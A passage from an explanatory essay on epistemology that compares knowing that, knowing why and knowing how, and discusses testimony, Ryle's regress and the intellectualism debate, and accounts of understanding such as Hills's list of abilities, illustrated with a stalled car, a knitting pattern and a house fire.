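# Knowing That, Knowing Why and Knowing How: Why Understanding and Skill Are Hard to Pass On

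## What it is to know that, know why and know how, and to pass knowledge on

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, how people get it and why it is valuable. Introductory courses usually begin by dividing knowledge into kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the customary list: acquaintance, such as knowing one's mother or a friend; knowledge of facts, such as that Turin is in Italy; and knowing how to do something, such as play the piano or make a pie. Understanding has no settled place on this list, though philosophers now write a good deal about it. Many of them hold that people can easily pass on facts by word of mouth, but cannot so easily pass on understanding or know-how that way.

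A car that will not start illustrates most of the distinctions. Suppose Ruth turns the key and hears only a click. She now knows that the car will not start. This is propositional knowledge, or knowing that, which is knowledge of a fact she could state in a that-clause. Her neighbour Tom tests the battery and tells her it is flat. Ruth believes him, and he is right. She now knows why the car will not start, because she has the correct answer to that question.

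She may still have no idea what a battery has to do with it. On most accounts, understanding why something happens requires grasping how its cause brings it about. The battery powers a small electric motor, which turns the engine until the fuel begins to burn, and without enough charge the motor cannot turn the engine. Someone who grasps this can work out things nobody has told her, such as that the headlights will probably be dim too, or that more petrol will not help. Knowing how is different from both. Tom can start the car with jump leads and his own car's battery. Ruth could follow the whole explanation and still be unable to do that, and plenty of people can attach jump leads correctly without knowing why they work.

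Philosophers disagree about whether understanding why goes beyond knowing why. Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, doubts that ordinary speech separates them. Applied to the car example, his point is that Ruth might say she knows it is the battery but doesn't really *know* why the car won't start, since she can't see how a flat battery would stop it. She might just as naturally say that she understands why it won't start (the battery) but doesn't get how a flat battery does that. Either verb can mean knowing the cause or also grasping how it produces the effect. People also speak of understanding a thing, such as photosynthesis or the Vietnam War, and Hazlett assumes that this too requires a grasp of explanatory connections.

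### Why grammar is a poor guide

The labels come from English phrases, but the phrase is not a reliable guide to the kind of knowledge. Someone can know how turbines generate electricity, and someone can know how to play cricket, but as Hazlett notes, only the cricketer has practical knowledge. The other person has factual knowledge, or an understanding of turbines, and may never have touched one. Similarly, Tom could have learned from a book how a starter motor works without being able to use jump leads. People can also describe practical knowledge without the word "how" and factual knowledge without the word "that". A woman who knows her way around Edinburgh has a practical ability, and a man who knows where he left his phone knows a fact. Someone who "understands that the flight is late" simply knows that it is late.

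The classicist and philosopher Myles Burnyeat, in *Episteme*, adds some awkward cases. "He knows how to find her" might describe a talent for hide-and-seek, but it usually means that he knows where she is. A visitor to the Houdini museum at Niagara Falls can learn a lot about how Houdini made his escapes without becoming any better at escaping. Burnyeat also thinks the standard list of three kinds of knowledge belongs to a particular time and place. The list combines Bertrand Russell's contrast between knowing things and knowing truths with the contrast between knowing how and knowing that, which Gilbert Ryle made famous in the 1940s. Textbooks repeated it from the 1950s onwards.

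Ancient Greek fits the list poorly. Scholars had hoped to match each of its three verbs for knowing to one kind of knowledge, with *gignōskein* as the verb for acquaintance. The linguist John Lyons counted the constructions in Plato's works, and by the figures Burnyeat cites, *gignōskein* takes a person as its object 27 times and a that-clause or an indirect question 66 times.

The kinds may still be real, but anyone who wants to keep them apart needs an argument that doesn't rest on the verbs. Some philosophers doubt that the division is sound. Moss (2025), in *Knowledge-that Is Knowledge-of*, argues that knowing a fact and knowing a person or a city are the same relation, in which some part of reality is open to the knower rather than obscure. On this view, the relation comes in degrees, and understanding a complicated thing means knowing it very well. She leaves know-how out of her account.

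### True belief and luck

A true belief is not always knowledge. If Ruth had guessed that the battery was flat because batteries were the only car part she could name, her belief would have been true, but few people would call it knowledge. One traditional remedy was to add a third condition, justification, so that knowing something means believing it truly and with good reason.

In 1963 Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* described a man who meets all three conditions and still does not know. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job, because the company's president told him so. He has also counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true and he has good grounds for it, but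 those grounds all concern Jones, and the coins that make it true are his own, which he has never counted.

Epistemic luck is this kind of luck in how a belief came to be true. The view that it rules out knowledge is very common; the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* finds versions of it in Russell in 1912 and in several later writers. Philosophers can also use epistemic luck to compare mental states. If luck that would spoil knowledge leaves someone's understanding or skill intact, that is some reason to think that understanding or skill is not a kind of factual knowledge.

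### Learning by being told

Ruth took Tom's word about the battery without testing it. Philosophers use the word "testimony" for any case like this, in which one person says that something is so and another believes it on that person's word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* treats the simplest case as uncontroversial. If Gretchen knows that the bakery is closed and tells you, then, if all goes well, you can know it too. Much of what anyone knows about history, science or other people comes from testimony.

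The simplest theory of learning from what others tell us is that knowledge passes from speaker to hearer. If the speaker knows something, and the hearer believes it on her word and has no good reason to doubt it, then the hearer knows it too; and a hearer can learn something this way only from somebody who knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Jennifer Lackey with counterexamples to both claims. In one, a creationist teacher tells her class what the textbooks say about human evolution. She does not know it, because she does not believe it, yet her pupils seem to learn it from her. In the other, Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said. Kevin knows he is moving to Brooklyn and tells Quinn so. It is hard to say that Quinn then knows it, because he would have believed the opposite just as readily.

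Quinn's case suggests that the hearer has to contribute something, and philosophers disagree about how much. Reductionists say she needs positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable, and argue that it is foolish to trust an anonymous blogger. Non-reductionists say she may believe what people tell her unless she has a reason not to. Their example is a traveller who asks a stranger the way to the hotel and seems entitled to believe the answer.

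Hazlett lists three requirements that any hearer must meet. She must have the concepts needed to think the thought, work out what the speaker is telling her, and check the speaker's credibility as far as the situation requires. Ruth did this in a moment. If Tom had told her that the solenoid was failing to engage the pinion, she would have learned much less. So the ordinary assumption that telling passes facts on is sound for cases like the bakery, but it depends on the hearer being able to meet these requirements.

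### Plato's jury and the road to Larissa

Plato seems to have been less willing to count hearsay as knowledge. In his *Theaetetus*, probably written around 369 BC, Socrates and the young mathematician Theaetetus try to define *epistēmē*, which Harold North Fowler's 1921 translation renders as "knowledge". Theaetetus proposes that it is true opinion, and Socrates replies with an example from the law courts. Speakers there have only as much time as the water-clock allows, which is too little to teach the jurors what happened in a robbery but enough to persuade them. If the jurors reach the correct verdict from hearsay, about matters that one can know only by having seen them, they have a true opinion but no *epistēmē*, so the two cannot be the same.

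Socrates' two reasons why the jurors lack knowledge seem to conflict. If they lack it because the water-clock cut the trial short, a longer trial might have given them knowledge, but no trial could if they lack it because they did not see the robbery. Burnyeat called this a paradox. Nawar (2013), in *Knowledge and True Belief at Theaetetus 201a–c*, thinks a careful reading resolves it, because Socrates says only that *some* things are knowable by eyewitnesses alone. On Nawar's view, both reasons rest on the idea that people must gain knowledge through their own activity. People who see or learn something are using an ability of their own, whereas a clever speaker simply produces a belief in the jurors.

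Scholars also often cite the passage in Plato's *Meno* about the road to Larissa, a town in Thessaly. A man who has the right opinion about the road, but has never travelled it, will guide people there just as well as a man who knows the way. Meno wonders why anyone should then prize knowledge more highly. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which according to legend would run away unless their owner tied them up. True opinions also run away, he says, until one fastens them with "causal reasoning", in W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation; then they become knowledge and stay put. Ruth's borrowed belief about the battery is a fair modern example. It will get the car repaired as surely as Tom's will, but if the next passer-by confidently blames the fuel pump, she will have little reason to keep it.

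Some scholars translate *epistēmē* as "understanding", partly because of this talk of fastening by causes. Aristotle's usage is a second reason, since on Burnyeat's reading, to have *epistēmē* that something is so is, roughly, to know that it is so *because* of something else. *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How* (Grimm 2019) gives a third. Nearly all philosophers today think that one person can easily give another knowledge by testimony, but the ancients, on this reading, thought *epistēmē* hard or impossible to give in that way, so "knowledge" is a bad translation.

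What the jury passage shows depends on how *epistēmē* is translated. If it means knowledge in the modern sense, Socrates is denying that jurors can learn from witnesses that a robbery took place, which is hard to square with Gretchen and the bakery. If it means understanding, he can accept that jurors learn the fact and deny only that they understand it. But then it is hard to see why an eyewitness would have *epistēmē*, since watching a robbery does not explain it. Other scholars keep the word "knowledge" but narrow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* uses "scientific knowledge", and Moss suggests that Plato meant one special and demanding kind of knowledge, a deep grasp of ultimate reality. Taken alone, the jury passage is therefore weak evidence for any view about what people can learn from ordinary telling.

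### Handed over whole, or in parts

Transmission, in this debate, means that a hearer comes to have the speaker's knowledge, understanding or know-how through what the speaker communicates. Grimm illustrates two senses of the word with the example of a corkscrew. He can hand it to you whole, or he can take it apart first and give you the pieces in a box. The second is less clearly a case of giving you the corkscrew, even if there is some temptation to call it that, because a host who asked for a corkscrew at dinner and got the pieces would not think they had been given one.

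Grimm distinguishes two kinds of transmission. In pure transmission, the recipient does little or no work. In some-work-required transmission, the recipient has to put together what is being passed on, and may fail. If this takes enough work, it becomes doubtful whether anyone has transmitted anything.

Grimm argues that how easily knowing that, knowing why and knowing how can be passed on depends, for all three, on whether the hearer is ready. This goes against a common view, on which telling Ruth that the battery is flat is like handing her the whole corkscrew, while Tom's account of the battery, the motor and the engine is more like handing her the box of parts. Tom can state each connection, but Ruth has to see for herself how they fit together, which is roughly why Burnyeat thought that words alone could not convey understanding. On the same view, instructions for the jump leads are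 also like a box of parts, because she has to turn them into movements of her hands.

Philosophers who think that understanding cannot be passed on by telling are called pessimists, and their opponents are called optimists. Hazlett points out that pessimists are making a comparison, since they claim that understanding cannot be passed on by telling *in the way that factual knowledge can*. They therefore need to show that telling fails for understanding in some way that it does not fail for facts, and examples of explanations that baffled the listener are not enough by themselves. The same goes for anyone who makes the parallel claim about know-how.

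The first question is whether knowing that, understanding why and knowing how are different kinds of knowledge, or whether the last two are also knowledge of facts. The second is whether understanding and know-how are harder to pass on than facts. Philosophers often use the second question to answer the first, arguing that if people can pass on facts by telling but can't pass on know-how that way, then know-how can't be knowledge of facts. That inference needs some care, because certain facts are also very hard to convey, and nobody counts them as a separate kind of knowledge for that reason.

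## Arguments over whether know-how is knowledge of facts

For about half a century, most philosophers denied that know-how is knowledge of facts, largely because of Gilbert Ryle. In his lecture *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) attacked what philosophers now call intellectualism, the view that know-how is a kind of knowledge of facts. The best-known version of his attack is in *The Concept of Mind* (Ryle, 1949). In *Knowing How*, a survey of the debate, Cath (2019) finds only occasional challenges to this orthodoxy before 2001. That year, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended intellectualism in an article also called *Knowing How*, and philosophers have been arguing about it ever since.

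### Ryle's regress

Ryle argued against the doctrine that doing something intelligently means first thinking of a suitable rule and then carrying it out. On that view, a chef would have to recite the recipe to himself before he could cook from it. Ryle objected that people can also think of rules intelligently or stupidly. If every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of thinking, that earlier act would need one before it, and nobody could ever begin. In the 1945 lecture he compared this to borrowing, since nobody could get a loan if nobody had any money to start with.

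Philosophers disagree about how to set the argument out. The simplest version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has three premises:

- Anyone who does something uses her knowledge of how to do it.
- Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition.
- To use her knowledge of a proposition, a person must contemplate that proposition.

Suppose Tom uses his know-how to clip jump leads to a flat battery. If that know-how consists in knowing a proposition, perhaps that the red clamp goes on the positive terminal, he has to contemplate the proposition to use it. But contemplating is also something he does, so it requires knowing how to contemplate. That would consist in knowing another proposition, which he would also have to contemplate, and so on without end, so he could never connect the leads. People can connect jump leads, so at least one premise is false. Ryle rejected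 the intellectualist premise that know-how consists in knowing a proposition.

Carl Ginet instead rejected the premise about contemplation. In 1975 he pointed out that a person leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door automatically. She acts on her knowledge that this will open it, without needing to put the thought into words, even silently.

Stanley and Williamson also argued that the premise about doing things is plausible only for things people do intentionally. People don't digest food by knowing how to, and a clumsy man who trips is not using any knowledge of how to trip, although a clown who trips on purpose is. A driver who brakes at a red light need not have intended to contemplate the fact that the light is red. If contemplating is not always intentional, it does not always require know-how, and the regress stops. Alva Noë suggested that the driver might be contemplating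 intentionally but unconsciously. That would save the argument only if people did this every time they used something they knew, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no clear reason to think they do.

These replies are so easy to make that some readers have wondered whether anyone ever held the view Ryle attacked. Stanley called the view manifestly absurd. Kremer (2017), in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*, finds very similar views in the writings of G. F. Stout and Susan Stebbing, whose books Ryle owned. Kremer also shows that the words "intellectualism" and "anti-intellectualism" were already common in a long dispute about human motivation, and he thinks Ryle meant to reject both positions. This history shows that Ryle didn't invent his opponent, but it doesn't help his argument against anyone who accepts Ginet's point about the door.

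The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* defends Ryle differently. Modern intellectualists often say that an action is intelligent because of an inner state of grasping a proposition, not because of a separate act of thinking about that proposition. According to the supplement, they cannot bring in such states without begging the question against Ryle. That seems a fair reading of him, but it also limits his argument, because the regress does not refute the view of someone who believes in these states for other reasons.

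### Knowing which rule to use

The regress argument can be made without assuming that people contemplate a fact before acting on it. Ryle asked why a hero about to swim out to a drowning man thinks of the appropriate maxim, and not of a cooking recipe or a rule of logic. Even the right maxim is general, so the hero still has to fit it to this particular sea and swimmer. Perhaps, then, using any piece of factual knowledge requires knowing how to use it. If that know-how is also factual knowledge, the hero must know how to use it too, and the regress starts again.

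One reply is that people do not usually have to do anything to use what they know, because it happens more like a reflex. Stanley adds that if using factual knowledge always required further know-how, using know-how presumably would too, so Ryle's own account would also lead to a regress.

Brian Weatherson revived the argument in 2017 with a version that does not mention intention. A driver who remembers to check her blind spot while reversing is performing intelligently, even though she did not set out to remember. People can apply their factual knowledge intelligently or unintelligently, depending on whether they think of a maxim that fits the situation. If every intelligent performance manifests know-how, then the driver manifests know-how when she applies her factual knowledge intelligently. For an intellectualist, this know-how is more factual knowledge, and if she applies that intelligently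 too, she manifests still more know-how, and so on without end.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that "manifest" has two senses. The rings of a tree manifest its age because they are evidence of it, but its age does not guide them. Similarly, the driver's well-timed check may be good evidence that she knows how to reverse, even if no further knowledge guided her to it. This stops the regress, but something still has to bring the right maxim to her mind at the right moment, and on this account it is not more factual knowledge. Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer accept this, and say that automatic mechanisms, which are not themselves intelligent, apply what a person knows. Ellen Fridland and others object that an unintelligent mechanism could just as well have picked the wrong proposition, or applied the right one badly.

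Cath regards the matter as still open. The regress does not seem to refute intellectualism, but it does mean intellectualists must explain how knowing a fact leads to the right action at the right time.

### The stupid chess player

Ryle also argued that no amount of information is enough for skill. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical tip he knows. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly. An intellectualist might say that the opponent has only learned the words, or that he fails to think of the right tip at the right moment. Ryle replied that even if the right tip occurred to him, he might not see that it applied, or how to apply it. Telling him when and how to apply it would only give him one more truth to apply.

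Ryle thought reasoning worked the same way, and borrowed a puzzle from Lewis Carroll to show it. Suppose a pupil agrees that if the battery is flat the car won't start, and agrees that the battery is flat, but does not see that the car won't start. His teacher tells him that if those two things are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too, but still doesn't see that the car won't start. Adding a fourth statement wouldn't help. Ryle thought the pupil lacked the ability to draw a conclusion from truths he already accepted, and that this ability was not knowledge of another truth.

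Stanley answers that a pupil like this does not understand the word "if", and so has not really accepted the premises. This answer depends on a disputed theory of meaning, on which understanding "if" makes a person disposed to draw such conclusions. Even if the theory is right, it supports part of Ryle's view, because grasping a proposition would then involve being able to do something with it.

Ryle believed that skill could exist without the information, too. A witty man can make good jokes without a recipe for them. A boy can learn chess without ever being able to state the rules, by watching others play and noticing which of his own moves they refuse to allow. People reasoned correctly before Aristotle wrote down the principles of reasoning. "Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed," Ryle said. These examples are less of a problem for intellectualists, because people know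 many facts they would struggle to put into words. The boy may know that the knight moves like *this*, and show it by moving the piece, even if he can't describe the move.

Philosophers now tend to use simpler examples than chess. In one from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a swimming instructor points to someone in the pool and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes her, and she is right. He now knows a true answer to the question of how he could swim, but he might drown if someone threw him into the pool. In a similar example from Cath, Stephanie has never touched a violin, but she can watch a violinist and know that this is a way to play, and even that she could play this way after enough training.

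### Knowing in part and knowing better

Skill comes in degrees. A chess champion knows the game better than an ordinary player and still has more to learn. Ryle thought that knowledge of a fact does not come in degrees. A boy may know only some of the counties of England, but he cannot partly know that Sussex is one of them. Ryle saw the same difference in learning. He wrote that "truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated," and that we can ask at what moment someone found out a fact, but not at what moment she acquired a skill.

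Carlotta Pavese, who has done much to develop intellectualism, replies that knowledge of facts comes in degrees whenever the facts together answer a question. A guest who saw only some of the people at a party knows in part who came, and another guest may know a better answer. Similarly, someone who knows how to mix and knead dough but not how to tell when it has risen knows only part of how to make bread. Cath finds this convincing. Moss, who thinks that knowing a fact is a matter of degree, would reject Ryle's contrast.

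The reply works well for baking bread, which has stages. It is less obviously right for a violinist who plays the same piece more evenly this year than last, because it is hard to say which proposition she has learned. An intellectualist can say that she now knows a better way to play it, and that she needed months of practice before she could think of that way as a player needs to. This answer then depends largely on what thinking of it as a player involves.

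### From "knows where" to "knows how"

So far the intellectualists have only been answering objections. Stanley and Williamson's main positive argument is about grammar. Consider these sentences:

- Ruth knows where her jump leads are.
- Ruth knows who can start her car.
- Ruth knows what to do in an emergency.
- Ruth knows how to start her car.

In each of the first three sentences, a question follows the word "knows". Linguists generally hold that such a sentence is true if the person knows a proposition that answers the question. Ruth knows where the leads are if she knows, for instance, that they are in the boot. The last sentence seems to have the same structure. Stanley and Williamson therefore conclude that Ruth knows how to start her car if she knows a proposition that answers the question of how to start it.

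The phrase "how to start her car" is ambiguous in two ways. It can refer to Ruth herself or to people in general, and to how they *should* start the car or how they *could*. Of the four possible readings, the one that matters for know-how is how Ruth herself could start the car. She does not need to know every method, just as someone who has one good recipe knows how to make pasta even if there are fifty others. So a person knows how to do something when she knows, of at least one way, that it is a way for her to do it.

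The beginner at the swimming pool already knows that much. To exclude him, Stanley and Williamson add one more condition, and the full intellectualist formula is:

> S knows how to do A if and only if, for some way w, S knows that w is a way for S to do A, while thinking of w in a practical manner.

The part of the formula about a practical manner does not come from the grammar. Ruth can know where her jump leads are without thinking of the boot in any special manner. Even if the comparison with "knows where" and "knows who" is sound, it supports only the earlier part of the formula, and the part about a practical manner needs a separate defence.

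### French, Italian and Russian

Some other languages can describe know-how without a question word like "how". In French, "Marie sait nager" is literally "Marie knows to swim", and Italian has "Maria sa nuotare". Ian Rumfitt raised this in 2003 as an objection to arguing from English. Stanley answered that such sentences contain a question word that speakers do not pronounce.

That answer does not work for Russian, which has a separate verb, *umet'*, for knowing how to do things. It takes an infinitive but never a question or a that-clause, so there is no place for a hidden question word. A Russian speaker can also say without contradiction that John knows (*znaet*) how to play the piano but does not know how (*ne umeet*) to play it. Some philosophers conclude that the English "knows how" is ambiguous between two states that Russian distinguishes. They see a trace of the same difference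 in English, where someone who "learnt to swim" must have become able to swim, while someone who "learnt how to swim" perhaps need not have.

One reply, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the Russian sentence makes sense if it means that John knows how *one* plays the piano but does not know how to play it *himself*. English speakers can draw the same distinction, which concerns who the question is about rather than two kinds of knowing. Another argument is that if "knows how to swim" correctly translates a Russian sentence with *umet'*, the two must be true in the same circumstances. So if the English sentence is true only of people who know a certain proposition, the Russian one must be as well.

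The point about John seems right, and it shows that intellectualists can account for the Russian evidence. The argument from translation adds less than it appears to, because translation gives no reason to start from English rather than Russian. Someone who thought that *umet'* stood for an ability could use the same translation to conclude that "knows how" does too.

Many philosophers also doubt that grammar can settle what know-how is. Critics say grammar could show at most that know-how is *some* relation to a proposition, which need not have the other features of knowledge, such as justification. Cath answers that Stanley and Williamson rely on an unstated premise, that "knows" means the same thing in all these sentences. This premise makes the argument valid, but it is close to what the two sides are arguing about.

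### Thinking of a way in a practical manner

Philosophers call a way of thinking about something a "mode of presentation", and it might affect whether a person acts. Suppose Ruth looks at a shop's security screen and sees a woman whose handbag is hanging open. She knows that *that woman's* bag is open but does nothing. She closes it only when she realises that she is the woman, though the woman and the bag are the same as before. Stanley and Williamson think that know-how involves something similar. The beginner and the swimmer may know the same thing about the same way of swimming, but only the swimmer thinks of that way in the manner that guides her arms and legs.

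John Koethe objected in 2002 that this simply relabels the skill. If thinking of swimming "in a practical manner" just means thinking of it as people do when they know how to swim, the formula uses know-how to explain know-how. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that such modes cannot solve the problem that the swimming case raises.

Stanley has tried to explain know-how without appealing to any special manner of thinking. "That is a way you could swim" might mean that you could swim that way as you are now, or that you could after training. He suggests that know-how requires knowing the former. It is false for a beginner, so he cannot know it, and the account correctly implies that he does not know how to swim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with an example from Glick. Mary is a skilled swimmer who loses her memory and forgets how she swims, although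 her body has not changed. Someone shows her a recording of herself swimming the day before and tells her that this is how she can swim in her present physical state. She now knows the fact that Stanley's account requires, but she would still drown.

Pavese answers by explaining what a practical manner of thinking is, using computer programs as a model. A program breaks a task into operations the machine can already carry out, and combines them in ways the machine can also handle. Suppose one calculator has multiplication built in and another can only add. The first can execute "multiply 6 by 4" directly, while the second needs "add 6 to itself until there are four sixes". So whether a program is usable depends on the machine that has to run it. On Pavese's view, a person thinks of a task practically when she represents all its parts, and how they fit together, through instructions she can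 carry out.

A knitting pattern for a plain square shows how this works with people:

1. Cast on twenty stitches.
2. Knit one row.
3. Purl the next row.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the piece is as tall as it is wide.
5. Cast off.

Suppose Ruth has knitted for years and Tom has never held a needle. Both read a pattern for a knitted square, and both now know that following it is a way to make one. Ruth can follow every line as written, but Tom gets stuck at "cast on". Ruth could break the lines into smaller steps for him. To knit a stitch, for example, he has to push the right-hand needle through the loop, wrap the yarn around its tip, draw the yarn through, and let the old loop slip off. If Tom can do those four things, he can follow the instruction, though slowly. If he keeps pulling the yarn too tight to get the needle in, more words may not help, and he will have to practise until he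 can do that step.

Ruth and Tom have the same list, and both believe it. But Ruth can perform steps that Tom can't, and on Pavese's account that is enough to give her a practical way of thinking of the task that he lacks. The account also explains why she can make the square, since being able to do all the parts and combine them amounts to being able to do the whole.

This answers the complaint that nobody could say what a practical manner was. It is less clear whether it answers Koethe's, because the explanation now relies heavily on Ruth's ability to purl. If that ability is itself know-how, it must be explained in the same way, by breaking purling into smaller and smaller steps until we reach movements that she can simply make. If those movements involve no knowledge, the explanation isn't circular. But her know-how then rests on bare abilities as well as on the facts she knows, which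 a follower of Ryle might welcome.

Neil Levy and Fridland make a related point about skilled movement. The representations that control it, as psychologists describe them, are not made up of concepts, so they do not look much like thoughts about ways of doing things. In later work, Pavese allows for such representations too. They are practical in her sense because they break a movement down into the most basic operations the system can perform.

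### The pianist, the ski instructor and Susie

Much of the argument depends on know-how being more than ability. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, an online journal of book reviews, suggests that many philosophers accepted Ryle's distinction because they had confused knowing how to do something with being able to do it. Several well-known examples show that a person can have one without the other.

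Stanley and Williamson describe a master pianist who loses her arms in an accident. They say she still knows how to play, although she no longer can. Paul Snowdon's example is a cook who still knows how to make Christmas pudding after an explosion has destroyed all the sugar in the world. Philosophers who think know-how requires ability reply that having a general ability is different from being able to do something here and now. Many of them follow Katherine Hawley, who proposed that a person who knows how to do something would succeed if she tried in normal circumstances. For these examples, normal circumstances include the cook having sugar and the pianist having arms.

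The same reply does not help with the example of a ski instructor who knows how to do a very difficult stunt but has never been good enough to do it, because she could not do it even in normal snow. Stanley and Williamson used this example too as evidence that know-how does not require ability, but Stanley later explained it differently. The instructor knows how one *ought* to do the stunt, which is why she can teach it, but she does not know how *she* could do it. On this view she lacks both the relevant know-how and the ability, so she is not an example of someone who has one without the other.

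John Bengson and Marc Moffett describe a harder case. Louis is a competent mathematician who knows how to use a method for finding any digit of π. But he could never find the digit at place 10⁴⁶, because no human could complete the calculation. If he still knows how to find it, he knows how to do something he could not do in any remotely normal circumstances. Cath thinks Hawley's approach can probably handle this case too. One could also say that Louis knows how to find only the digits of π that he is able to find.

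Hawley showed that being able to do something is not enough for knowing how to do it. In her example, Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks that her smoking will do it. Joe does not mind smoke, but whenever Susie smokes she taps on her cigarette packet without noticing, and he finds the tapping unbearable. So she succeeds whenever she tries to annoy him. She is able to annoy Joe, but most people would deny that she knows how to, because she is wrong about what annoys him.

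The usual explanation is that Susie cannot annoy Joe *intentionally*, because her tapping is what annoys him and she has no idea that she is doing it. Many philosophers on both sides have therefore concluded that knowing how to do something goes together with being able to do it intentionally. Intellectualists can add that Susie is mistaken about a fact, which suggests that having the facts right matters. But Susie's case shows only that a false belief about what one is doing can rule out know-how, not that everyone who has know-how has a true belief about how they do it. Kieran Setiya thinks that know-how is just the ability to act intentionally. Pavese argues that nobody can do something intentionally without a true belief about how to do it. If so, know-how would require factual belief even on Setiya's account.

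### What still divides the two sides

Recent intellectualists accept much of what Ryle wanted to show. Pavese and Cath both hold that someone who knows how to do something has the ability to do it, in the sense that they would succeed in the right circumstances. On Pavese's view, a person may need long practice to acquire know-how. An intellectualist can also agree that skilled people act without running through rules, and that Ryle's chess player would not improve by memorising more tips.

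Ryle's followers have also changed their views. Julia Annas worried that know-how without any factual knowledge could be no more than an "inarticulate practical knack". David Löwenstein and Joshua Habgood-Coote now say that the abilities that make up know-how involve knowing certain facts, though Benjamin Elzinga tries to explain what makes know-how intelligent without appealing to such knowledge. Williams (2007), in *Propositional knowledge and know-how*, concludes that know-how sometimes, but not always, consists in propositional knowledge. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, thinks that a theory of know-how has to account for both skill and rationality, and that these two demands are hard to reconcile.

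The remaining disagreement is largely about whether know-how explains knowledge of facts or the other way round. At the end of his lecture, Ryle imagined having memorised the distance from Oxford to Henley as part of a list. Someone then tells him how far Henley is from Nettlebed, which lies between the two. If he still cannot work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford, Ryle thought, we would say that he no longer really knows the distance he memorised. On this view, a person must know how to use a fact to know it properly. An intellectualist can welcome this, because if knowledge of facts already includes the power to use it, it may be able to guide action on its own. Ryle instead concluded that know-how comes first and knowledge of facts depends on it.

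In the case of swimming, the question is whether someone can swim because she knows, in a practical manner, that this is a way for her to do it, or whether we credit her with that knowledge only because she can swim. Watching her swim will not settle this. Examples of people who have the skill without the factual knowledge would help, and critics of intellectualism believe they have some. They point to people who learned a skill from instructions that were right only by luck, and to patients with amnesia who improve at a task they cannot remember having practised. They also argue that it is harder to pick up know-how than facts from what other people say.

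## Arguments over whether understanding is more than knowing why

Philosophers who think that understanding why goes beyond knowing why usually argue from Duncan Pritchard's example of a house fire. In the version Carter and Pritchard give in *Knowledge-How and Cognitive Achievement*, a man called Campbell comes home to find that his house has burned down. A fire officer explains that faulty wiring caused the fire, and Campbell tells his young son. The boy knows what faulty wiring is but has no clear idea how it could set a house on fire.

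The boy seems to know that the house burned down because of faulty wiring. His father is a reliable source, and the boy doesn't believe just anything people tell him. Many philosophers also hold that knowing why something happened is just knowing that it happened because of a particular cause, in the same way that you know where the jump leads are if you know that they are in the boot. If so, the boy knows why the house burned down. But Carter and Pritchard deny that he understands why, because he can't see how the faulty wiring led to the fire.

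Carter and Pritchard explain the difference by saying that understanding is an achievement, a success that comes from a person's own ability. An archer achieves something if she hits the target through skill, but not if one gust of wind blows her arrow off course and another happens to blow it back. A visitor who asks the way in a strange city and gets a correct answer comes to know the way, but most of the credit belongs to the local who told him. Carter and Pritchard think the boy's knowledge about the fire likewise rests mostly on his father's abilities, whereas understanding would have to rest on his own.

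### What the boy can't do

This tells us where understanding has to come from, but not much about what it consists in. Alison Hills gives a fuller answer in *Understanding Why* (2016). On her view, someone who understands why the house burned down has grasped the link between the fire and the reason for it, and to grasp a link is to have it "under your control". Let *p* be the thing to be explained and *q* the reason for it. A person who understands why *p* believes that *p*, believes that *q* is why *p*, and in the right circumstances can do six things:

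1. Follow an explanation of why *p* that someone else gives.
2. Explain why *p* in her own words.
3. Conclude from *q* that *p* is true, or probably true.
4. Conclude from a similar reason, *q′*, that a similar thing, *p′*, is true or probably true.
5. Give *q* as the explanation when she learns that *p*.
6. Give *q′* as the explanation when she learns that *p′*.

In the case of the fire, *p* is that the house burned down and *q* is that its wiring was faulty. A similar reason is that a lamp cord under a rug is frayed, and the result might be that the rug catches fire. A similar event to explain is that a neighbour's shed burned down after a heater had run all night on a thin extension lead.

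| Ability | The boy | His father | An electrician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow an explanation | Follows "it was the wiring", but gets lost when the officer mentions a loose joint | Follows an account of hot wires and dry timber | Follows the full technical report |
| 2. Explain in own words | Repeats what his father said | "A bad wire got hot and the wood next to it caught fire" | Explains how a loose joint could overheat without tripping the circuit breaker |
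| 3. From the faulty wiring to the fire | Only by remembering that the two went together | Sees that bad wiring could burn a house down | Can say which faults probably would |
| 4. From the lamp cord to the rug | Sees no danger | Moves the cord | Moves the cord and checks the socket for scorching |
| 5. From the fire to the faulty wiring | Gives the right answer from memory | Gives it, and can say how the wiring did it | Gives it, and knows which faults to look for |
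| 6. From the shed fire to its cause | Has no idea, or guesses "faulty wiring" again | Suspects the extension lead | Asks whether the lead was coiled up, which would have made it hotter |

The boy does better on the third and fifth abilities than one might expect. If he has simply learned that "faulty wiring" goes with "fire", he can produce one when he hears the other. He fails when the case changes, so the lamp cord and the shed test understanding better than the original fire does. Hills earlier made a similar point with a moral example. Someone learns from a reliable authority that eating meat is wrong because modern farming makes animals suffer. Asked about fish, or about animals kept in better conditions, he may have no answer.

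But Hills doesn't say exactly how similar the new case has to be. The boy could probably work out that faulty wiring might also burn down his grandmother's house, which is only barely a new case. His father can do everything on the list, but does most of it less well than the electrician. So it may seem that the boy understands a little, his father more and the electrician more still.

### Understanding as more knowledge

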